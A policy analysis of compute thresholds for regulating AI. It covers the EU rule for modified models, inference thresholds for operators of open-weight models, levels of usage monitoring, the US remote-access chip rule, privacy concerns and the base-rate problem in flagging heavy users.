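Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

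If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the test uses a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. These defaults can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and kept the figure secret, a modifier who couldn't estimate it would exceed the threshold with a hundredth of the compute allowed to one who knew it.

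The Commission wanted to cover only modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it expects a modification of this size to do so. It also expects such a modification to use a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright duties, and to change the systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed amount would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

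Modifiers who exceed the threshold usually have to document only what they changed and the data they used. If the model has systemic risk, however, they must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for such models. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission treats any further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle.

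Supporters like the rule because it affects almost no one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most companies can build on existing models without heavy regulation. When the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office knew of no modification then in use that would trigger the systemic-risk duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* adds that modifiers usually need the required documentation for other purposes.

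Critics doubt that compute is the right test. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They would compare the behaviour of the original and altered models, or use measures such as compute only after experiments have shown that these measures predict changes in behaviour. Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add a review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, notes that companies must still judge case by case whether a change is significant.

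Evidence suggests that the EU's threshold of a third is too high to catch many important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning measurably improves a language model, by about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold from 15%. Williams and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, in which most improvements made after training were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning in that study typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Someone modifying a model could therefore make it much more capable, or remove its safety training, while staying far below the EU's threshold.

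The Commission answers that the test is mainly for the future, when modifications will use more compute, and that it may change its approach. California's legislature set a similar threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold is slightly less than a third of the total for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

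SB 1047 also classed an unmodified copy, or a copy combined with other software, as a derivative of the original. The EU's compute test has a similar effect, because a company that only runs a model for longer, or in a better harness, adds no training compute. Hacker and Holweg conclude that using a model off the shelf typically leaves the main duties with the original provider and gives the deployer limited transparency duties. However, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that current definitions don't settle where a model ends and the system around it begins, or who counts as the provider in a complicated deployment.

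The EU also puts duties on deployers in other ways. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system designed for low-risk use can move into a higher risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. All of these rules depend on what the downstream company did to the model or chose to use it for, whereas an inference threshold would depend on how much the company used it. Such a threshold would cover far more organisations than the EU was willing to include.

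### Eight chips and the open-weight dilemma

Consider an organisation that owns one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Assume that the server achieves 30% of its maximum speed on average through the year:

8 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The server would reach a yearly trigger of 10^22 FLOP in about seven weeks. The table shows how many H100s, running at the same 30%, would reach various triggers in exactly a year.

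| Yearly trigger, FLOP | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 | 11 |
| 10^24 | 106 |
| 10^25 | 1,060 |

Thirty per cent may be too high, since inference often uses chips inefficiently. But the eight-chip server would still pass the lowest trigger, 10^22 FLOP, within the year at any average above 4% of its maximum speed.

An ordinary organisation could use that much. Suppose a hospital runs the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on its own server, so that patient records stay in the building. If 2,000 clinicians each have it read ten records of 50,000 tokens a day, the hospital processes a billion tokens a day and passes 10^22 FLOP in 50 days. A university department running experiments, or a small software firm with a few busy coding agents, could do the same. Under the EU's modifier rule, by contrast, the hospital could use its server to fine-tune a model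 trained with 10^25 FLOP for about 44 years before it reached the one-third threshold.

A trigger of 10^25 FLOP would exempt all these organisations, but it would also exempt anyone else with fewer than about a thousand chips. This matters because once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't withdraw their copies, repair the safeguards on them or cut off abusive users, as it could with a closed model. Goemans and colleagues worry that heavy inference will let malicious users get from open-weight models what they would otherwise have to coax out of a better-protected closed one. Such misuse is the strongest justification for an inference threshold, and a threshold that exempted operators would fail to cover it.

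So a legislature can cover operators, which means regulating universities, hospitals and small firms, or exempt operators, which leaves out the systems that nobody upstream can correct. Covering operators with the low trigger wouldn't add much safety, even if supporters were willing to accept the paperwork. A long agent task uses about 10^19 FLOP, so an operator could run nearly a thousand of them in a year and stay below 10^22. The case that worries Ord, in which a user multiplies the inference on a single answer by 100,000, uses about 2 × 10^20 FLOP with this model, so an operator could do that 49 times a year without reaching the trigger.

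The hospital exceeds the compute threshold because it uses the model for a great many ordinary tasks. The person with a dangerous project needs only a few answers, so he stays below the threshold, and lowering it further would bring in more hospitals long before it reached him.

The EU's treatment of open models doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it concerns developers. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model poses systemic risk. Those duties never applied to someone who merely runs such a model.

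The developer also couldn't easily impose a usage limit through the licence. The Commission doesn't accept a licence as free and open-source if it requires operators to get further permission above a certain number of monthly users. It would probably object to a compute threshold for the same reason, and the developer would then lose the exemption. The licence can include reasonable safety terms against particular dangerous uses, but these work only if the operator obeys them.

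### Ways to spare small operators

For closed models, a good reply to the whole objection is that the developer often runs the inference itself, so the duty can stay with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how many tokens an account uses, and they can test their models at larger inference budgets than any they sell. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers build "buffers" into their safety work, meaning extra margin for what customers are likely to do to a model later. These buffers could include an allowance for heavy inference. Developers could also run know-your-customer checks before selling very large inference budgets.

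Such a duty would matter because people misuse closed models through elaborate systems. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. When the developer runs the model, it has a record of the activity and can stop it.

Some closed models run on other companies' clouds, and the developer and the cloud company would have to agree on who reports what. A customer who splits a project between several developers would escape, since each would see only part of it, and anyone running stolen weights would escape too. But an ordinary business that buys access to a closed model would have no new duty, and much of the objection about deployers would disappear.

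Hosting companies could play the same role for many users of open-weight models by reporting usage and enforcing limits. A small firm that rents access to a hosted model would then only need to give accurate information about itself. Hosting would also help with a weakness of open weights. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

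This remedy works best when the host runs the model. If an operator rents bare chips and loads the model himself, the provider could report the total hours but little else. An operator who owns the hardware has no host, so the remedy doesn't cover the hospital with its own server or anyone else who can afford a similar machine. Customers may also switch to hosts in countries without the rule. Ansari, reviewing other researchers' work, concludes that a regime focused only on the largest cloud companies would leave open-weight deployment ungoverned.

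The law could apply to these owners directly but scale their duties to the amount of compute they use. An operator might have to register from 10^23 FLOP a year, file a short annual summary from 10^24 and carry out a full risk assessment from 10^25. On the assumptions above, the owner of the eight-chip server wouldn't even have to register, and only operators with more than a thousand H100s would have to do a full assessment. Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for those who modify models, with simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms, which would remain liable for any harm they cause. Light duties would also let regulators identify the larger operators, which Williams and colleagues count as a benefit because it would help regulators decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

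Scaling duties to an organisation's size would make the burden fair by matching it to what the organisation can afford, but a small group with one server can still be dangerous. Williams and colleagues discuss adding a general criterion that would cover anyone who modifies a model and has reason to believe the change has raised the risk to an unacceptable level. A similar rule could apply to operators of any size, but even honest operators might find it hard to know when it applied to them. Liability has a different limit, since it generally applies only after somebody has suffered harm.

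A legislature could adopt all three remedies, since they cover different people. Developers would be responsible for closed models, hosts for rented access to open ones, and large owners of hardware for their own use. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on his own eight chips would still not be covered, unless the scaled duties began low enough to include the hospital.

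## What monitoring of usage would be needed

All three of those remedies require records of how much compute each user consumed. Opponents object that such records would amount to surveillance of ordinary users. Supporters reply that providers already keep most of them for billing. Both can be right, because some thresholds require only a count of rented chips, while others require someone to read users' prompts.

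### Five levels of monitoring

If a law firm uses a hosted model to draft contracts, for example, an observer might want five kinds of record, each revealing more than the one before.

The least revealing record is the total of chip-hours billed (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). An H100 running at 30% of its maximum speed performs about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a regulator can roughly estimate computation from chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what compute providers already collect for billing and fraud detection, including the hours, the type and arrangement of the chips, the power they draw and the network traffic. An observer can learn the size of the service from the host's chip-hours, but nothing about the law firm.

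Next comes a know-your-customer check, in which the seller establishes who its customer is. The versions Ansari describes cover the customer's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Biden's 2023 order set a precedent by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. After this check, the observer knows that the law firm is a customer and who owns it.

A record of tokens per request shows when the firm sent each request and how large it was. This can reveal a lot even without the text. If the firm fed hundreds of long documents to the model every night for a week, someone who knew its clients might guess that a merger was coming.

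An observer who knows the type of workload can tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, and perhaps whether the model is writing code or answering questions. Monitoring could also cover the content of the prompts and outputs, which for a law firm includes its clients' secrets.

A threshold doesn't have to use these levels in order. The table sets out what each of the five possible thresholds would need.

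| What the law adds up | Records needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment's total | Total tokens or chip-hours for each model | The host can add up all users without naming any |
| A customer's total | Chip-hours or tokens, and identity, from every provider | The total belongs to a person or company |
| The rate of computation | Number and speed of the chips; type of workload if the cap covers only one connected system | Unrelated customers may share a cluster |
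| Inference added to the training count | Tokens per request, type of workload and the model's history | Somebody must separate training from inference and trace distillation |
| Compute per task | Tokens per request, and some content to check the grouping | Somebody must decide which requests belong to one job |

For a closed model, a deployment's total inference compute is the least intrusive quantity to monitor, since the developer can report one number. The total is harder to monitor for an open-weight model because dozens of hosts may run it, and the regulator would need each of them to report which models its customers are running. A company that rents out bare chips doesn't normally know this.

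Compute per task, the subject of Ord's argument, is the most intrusive to monitor. A customer could attach a job number to each request, and the provider could then add up the tokens for each job without reading the requests. But the customer chooses the job numbers, so somebody would have to read the requests to check that five with different numbers weren't really one job.

### Why inference needs closer watching than training

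*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* contains the clearest statement of the objection, although its author, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks some broader form of compute governance will probably be necessary. He considers making cloud companies responsible for tracking large uses of inference compute. A company would detect when a customer's inference passed some level above the compute used to train the model. Unless the customer was authorised or trusted, the company would report the usage, and regulators could investigate whether it posed a risk.

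Caputo says monitoring usage would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because someone would have to learn what the compute was for. Very large training runs are rare and are themselves what the regulator is looking for. Once the regulator finds one, it knows it has the right company without seeing the training data, and it can ask the developer for tests of the model. Large amounts of inference are common and nearly all harmless, so the regulator learns very little from finding them and has to ask what the customer was doing.

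Training is also easier to recognise from outside than inference. Ansari's hardware paper reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use, without anyone reading the data being processed. Those results came from cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only separate training from other work, so a regulator of inference would still have to sort through everything that isn't training.

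Many large models contain groups of parameters called experts, and software chooses a few of them for each token. Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* that logs of these choices could distinguish coding from recalling facts or from long reasoning. No company in the study offers such logs to customers, though their systems produce the data internally. The logs would still not show whether someone looking for flaws in a program meant to repair or exploit them.

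The trigger Caputo describes would intrude on very few people. If the example model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a customer using a billion tokens a day would need 137 years to use as much on inference. Only the largest businesses would have to explain their usage. But the trigger would also miss almost everyone a regulator might worry about, and Caputo warns that dangerous uses might not need enough compute to stand out. Lowering the trigger would mean examining the purposes of far more innocent customers.

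### What providers can already do

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, is an attempt to find out how much of the necessary machinery exists. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing inference, of which six monitor use, seven verify that reports are true and seven restrict what a system can do. The evidence came from academic papers and from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, more briefly, Amazon. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale:

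- currently deployable
- near-term, or roughly two to three years away
- in need of research, or roughly five to ten years away
- speculative

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms were assessed as currently deployable. These include all seven for restricting use, such as rate limits and the power to suspend a customer, four of the six for monitoring, and four of the seven for verification. The other three verification mechanisms are all meant to prove to an outsider that a provider ran the computation it claims. A regulator could therefore get token counts quite soon but would mostly have to trust the provider to report them accurately.

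"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. Ansari notes that this doesn't make the whole governance mechanism ready. For example, providers authenticate the account behind each request, but this is not a full know-your-customer check. They can also record the region that handled a request, but this doesn't prove where the chips were.

The ratings are one person's judgement. As a small check, a second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari warns against reading much into either figure.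 Both disputed mechanisms are among the fifteen, so the second rater's view would reduce the total to at most thirteen, which would not change the broad picture.

The result depends much more on whether the deployer cooperates. Ansari considered four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it) at three levels of capability, for twelve cases in total. Token accounting was relevant to six cases and adequate in three. Account identity and request tracing were also relevant to six, and adequate in two. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari concludes that the readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

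This may be good enough for a reporting duty on established companies, since tax and accounting rules also depend on companies mostly keeping honest books. But it is a poor basis for a cap meant to stop a hostile government or a deployer who wants to hide something.

The records also don't last long. According to the documentation Ansari collected, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and OpenAI also has an option under which it retains no data. Google keeps logs for 90 days in its standard tier and 60 days in a separate tier for certain advanced models, including some Anthropic models that it hosts. A regulator who became suspicious of a project after six months would find at best the content from the last one to three months, and for some customers none.

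A provider can count a yearly compute total by keeping monthly sums and deleting everything else. Once the detailed logs are gone, though, it is hard to work out which requests belonged to one task. A law on compute per task would probably have to make providers keep those logs for longer, which would weaken one of the main protections customers now have, that their logs are deleted soon.

### Adding up one customer's use

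In the most developed proposal for light monitoring, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for know-your-customer schemes at companies that rent out compute for advanced AI development. As Ansari describes it in the hardware paper, a provider would track the total chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

If the law set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP per customer per year, that would be about 930,000 H100 chip-hours at 30% of maximum speed. The provider's billing system could issue a warning at half that figure and a report to the regulator at the full figure. Egan and Heim had training in mind, but the provider counts chip-hours the same way whether the customer trains a model or runs one, so the method would work for a combined total without being more intrusive.

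Converting chip-hours into FLOP gives only a rough figure. Over the same number of hours, a customer whose chips run at 5% of their maximum speed gets an eighth of the computation of one whose chips run at 40%. The simplest solution would be to write the threshold in chip-hours. This would also remove any need to look inside the machine, though the threshold would need adjusting as chips got faster.

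A bigger difficulty is that each provider sees only its customers' use of its own service. If a company uses 400,000 chip-hours at each of three providers, its total is 1.2 million, well over the trigger, but none of the three would issue the halfway warning. The company may not be hiding anything, since many businesses use several providers for reliability or because different models are available in different places. Ansari names this as the main limitation of billing records, which don't extend across providers or to hardware that a company owns. Providers would have to pool their records to know a customer's true total.

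Providers would find it difficult to pool their usage records. They would have to recognise when accounts under different names belong to the same parent company. They would also need a common unit, because one may bill by the chip-hour and another by the token.

Monitoring would also have to avoid counting the same computation twice. If a start-up buys tokens from a developer that runs its models on a rented cluster, the computation appears in the cloud company's records under the developer's name and again in the developer's records under the start-up's. A law based on each customer's total computation would have to specify whether this computation counts towards the developer's total or the start-up's.

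Somebody would then have to hold the combined records, which would show which companies depend on AI, how heavily, and from whom they buy it. This is information that competitors would want. Providers could report only customers whose use exceeds a minimum, which would keep small users out. A higher minimum would keep more ordinary businesses out of the database, but it would also miss more of the customers who spread their use across providers. Goemans and colleagues list coordination between cloud companies among the problems that nobody has studied in depth.

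### The American rule on remote access to chips

The US government has recently tried something close to this. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts how much advanced computing power data centres abroad may provide to companies from China and certain other countries.

American rules already prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. But renting time on the same chips in other countries appeared to be legal, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts how data centres grew up in South-East Asia to serve these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

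The new rule makes a supplier get a licence before exporting covered chips if it knows, or has reason to know, where they are going: to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in the listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that this is the sum of the performance of all the covered chips in a group. A single chip's figure is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

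990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is thus about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation of 750. The count includes chips across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting one system between two buildings.

The rule mostly requires the supplier to find out who the data centre's customers are, and whether they are companies from the listed countries or belong to such companies directly or indirectly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This gives data centres a strong commercial reason to check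 their customers, since suppliers may refuse to sell chips to a data centre that keeps no records.

The duty continues after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come under the rule if the data centre starts using them to serve restricted customers. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

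A government has decided it can require checks on customers of foreign data centres, and add up computing power across linked sites, without asking to see any prompts. This supports the claim that regulators can limit compute at the two least intrusive levels.

But the rule limits access to computing capacity, not inference itself. The threshold is based on the chips' maximum speed, however much they are used. A data centre that provided a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s would need a licence even if the chips ran at 5% of their maximum speed. One that provided 700 would not, even if they ran at 30% and so performed about four times as much computation. That would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, enough for 660,000 long agent tasks with the example model. The threshold doesn't depend on how many tokens the chips produce, how much computation goes into each answer or what the answers say.

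The Bureau of Industry and Security was mainly concerned with training. According to the summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restrictions will make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The rule also covers inference because the same chips can do both.

The exceptions and extensions make the rule depend on what the compute is for. It doesn't apply to computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to shoppers. According to Legal 500, the customer must use such a system only to rank, filter or suggest things, and the system may not generate new text, images or software. Anyone relying on this exception must report the company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks they carried out. To do this honestly, a data centre has to know what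 its customer runs, which it can't learn from an electricity bill.

The rule can also apply to a customer from an unlisted country if the data centre's compute is used to train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. The supplier therefore has to know something about its customer's customer and the purpose of the work. The Bureau began with a count of chips but ended up needing information about the type of workload, because it wanted to exempt harmless uses and cover indirect ones. There would be far more pressure to add exceptions to an inference threshold, because much more of the usage it covered would be harmless.

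The rule also does not solve the aggregation problem. It adds together data centres that share resources or workloads, which is easier than adding up everything one customer rents from unrelated companies.

Its legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. If it is unclear whether export law covers renting chips, a rule on how much compute a customer uses for each answer would presumably need new legislation.

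### Privacy, and ways to measure without reading

Even customer checks are controversial. Goemans and colleagues cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which argues that know-your-customer duties on cloud companies are incompatible with other laws, including privacy law. They have stronger doubts of their own about reading content, and question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with techniques designed to protect privacy. They point out that providers have also promised their customers confidentiality by contract.

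Caputo worries more about the government than the provider. He expects AI to become an essential part of how people act and develop themselves, and fears that a government able to monitor and control its use in detail could abuse people's rights. Even a perfectly secure record of everyone's questions to an AI system would be dangerous for a bad government to own. His objection has much less force against a record of how many chip-hours each company rented.

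Supporters can reply that providers already meter usage and that nobody regards a cloud bill as surveillance. Providers also already enforce limits. Anthropic, for example, allows customers in its highest numbered tier up to 10 million input tokens a minute, according to the documentation that Ansari collected. If a customer sent that many every minute for a year, processing them with the example model would take about 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who wanted a lower maximum for each customer would only need to have the provider lower its limit. This reply seems right for a customer's total at a single provider, where the privacy objection is weak.

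Providers can also look for misuse without keeping a record of everything. Goemans and colleagues describe automated monitoring that keeps and inspects particular logs only when a highly precise classifier finds signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. A provider could combine this with a check for sudden jumps in a customer's inference use. If both checks flagged a customer, the provider might be justified in examining a few raw logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer.

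This is much better than storing every prompt for a regulator to search, but it is still monitoring of content, because software must scan the prompts to find the worrying ones. How much privacy it preserves depends on how often the classifier raises false alarms and who decides what it looks for. The classifier also makes the compute threshold less important, because if it can find signs of work on a pathogen, the provider has a reason to investigate however much compute the customer has used. Goemans and colleagues think compute patterns would help only with misuse that benefits from a great deal of inference, such as searching for flaws in software, and they doubt that even this misuse would remain unusual enough to notice.

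All of these methods assume that the provider runs the model. They work much less well when customers rent chips and run their own models, because the provider then has no token counts or prompts. It has only the bill and measurements of power use and network traffic.

A provider could learn little from a customer's bill. A long agent task of 10^19 FLOP takes about nine chip-hours, or a little over an hour on a rented server with eight H100s. The case that worries Ord, a single answer with 100,000 times the usual inference, takes about 185 chip-hours, or a day on the same server. The provider would see a customer renting eight chips for a day, which is very common.

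Better hardware could supply some of the missing information. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. In principle, a customer could run its model there alongside a small approved program that counts tokens and reports only the total. The provider would learn how much inference took place without seeing the prompts. Ansari estimates that this technology is two to three years away for inference. Google already sells protected machines of this kind, but none of the four companies in the study offers them through the interface customers use to run its models. Goemans and colleagues say that monitoring content on rented hardware might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, the wider field that includes these environments.

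Another approach would be to count arithmetic operations on the chip itself. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, and Ansari's hardware paper discusses adapting them for regulation. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and they offer little assurance when the customer has a reason to misreport. The paper cites an estimate that purpose-built mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

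If these devices worked, they would give a regulator accurate totals from rented hardware with very little loss of privacy. Those totals would be enough to enforce a threshold on a customer's yearly use, but not one on compute per task. They would also do little to help the regulator decide whom to investigate, since a hospital reading patient records and a person planning an attack could use the same amount of compute.

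## Legitimate heavy users

Nearly everyone who uses a lot of inference compute is doing lawful work. Opponents conclude that a threshold would burden these users and find very few criminals. Supporters reply that the threshold only has to flag accounts for a closer look. How useful that would be depends largely on whether misuse takes an unusual amount of compute.

### Who uses the most

Programmers account for much of the heaviest use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many companies' models, programming grew from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November, as reported in OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025). Among OpenAI's business customers, the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

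Most consumers don't run agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a developer's summary of OpenAI's data, Vaughan (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of individual users ran Codex in a four-week period, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations. A consumer service can still use a lot of compute, but it spreads that compute across very many light users.

Even among programmers, a small minority uses most of the tokens. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, used nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. These users therefore averaged roughly 17 times as many tokens as the rest. Heavy users often run several agents at once. Of the most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new agent while another was still working, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

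Spending varies even more between companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. The top 1% of firms spent about $7,450 per employee per month on AI, about 650 times the median firm's $11.38. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, Ramp's economist has also said that 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is only a rough guide to compute, because prices differ between models.

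Some of the largest customers use AI models to serve many users of their own. PYMNTS reports that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at one point in 2025. Both serve a great many programmers, so a very large total for either company is not evidence of heavy use by any one person.

The heaviest users' total compute is comparable to that of training runs. By late 2025, nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations* reports that Meta's employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. If none were cached and the model had 100 billion active parameters, as in the earlier examples, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's training threshold. Many probably were cached, which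 could lower the figure to around 10^24. Some heavy use is neither dangerous nor especially useful. Meta had been encouraging its staff to use as many tokens as possible, and one employee built a dashboard that ranked the top 250 users.

AI developers are also among the heaviest users of their own models. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says that one person at the company uses about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside it uses even more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's staff at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents. A threshold on customers would not cover developers' internal use unless the law also counted it.

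### Two documented projects

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in May 2026 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, at least two others looked for errors in it, and the agents then applied the fixes. The project used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cached tokens, and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest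 in that comparison, but the token counts are unusually detailed.

With the example model, the new tokens take 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting the cached tokens in full raises the total to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether a yearly trigger of 10^22 FLOP applied to this one project would therefore depend on how the law treated cached tokens. Fable 5 may be larger than the example model, which would raise both totals in proportion.

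The project could easily have looked suspicious to an outsider. Dozens of agents worked day and night on low-level code, and many searched for memory errors, which attackers also look for.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and about half of those in the main catalogue remain unsolved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test of 68 difficult ones. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. The other four models solved none.

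Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and at most about $5,000 together, so around 98% of the money went on failed attempts.

AI companies may be running larger research projects internally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained such results, including how much inference compute they used.

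### The base-rate problem

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which ten are malicious. A rule flags the 1% of accounts that use the most compute, and half of the malicious accounts are in that group. The rule flags 10,000 accounts to find five. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

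share of flagged accounts that are malicious = (share of all accounts that are malicious × share of malicious accounts flagged) ÷ share of all accounts flagged

In this case, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious is (0.00001 × 0.5) ÷ 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A flagged account is 50 times more likely to be malicious than one picked at random, but nearly all flagged accounts are still innocent.

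The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Accounts flagged | Malicious accounts found | Accounts flagged for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| The rule catches all ten | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 accounts are malicious, and the rule catches half | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| The rule flags only the top 0.01% and still catches five | 100 | 5 | 20 |
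| The rule flags only the top 0.01% and catches one | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Malicious accounts use no more compute than others | 10,000 | 0.1 on average | 100,000 |

Catching every malicious account only halves the number of false alarms for each one caught. The rule improves much more if malicious accounts are common, or if they use so much compute that a very high threshold still catches them. If they use the same amount as everyone else, the rule is no better than picking accounts at random.

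Whether one in 2,000 is good enough depends on the harm at stake. If each review took two hours, the provider would need about a dozen full-time staff for a year to examine 10,000 accounts, and would spend 4,000 hours for each malicious account it found. That would be too much work to catch someone who writes spam, but worthwhile if it reliably stopped someone from making a biological weapon, so the base rate alone isn't enough to reject the proposal.

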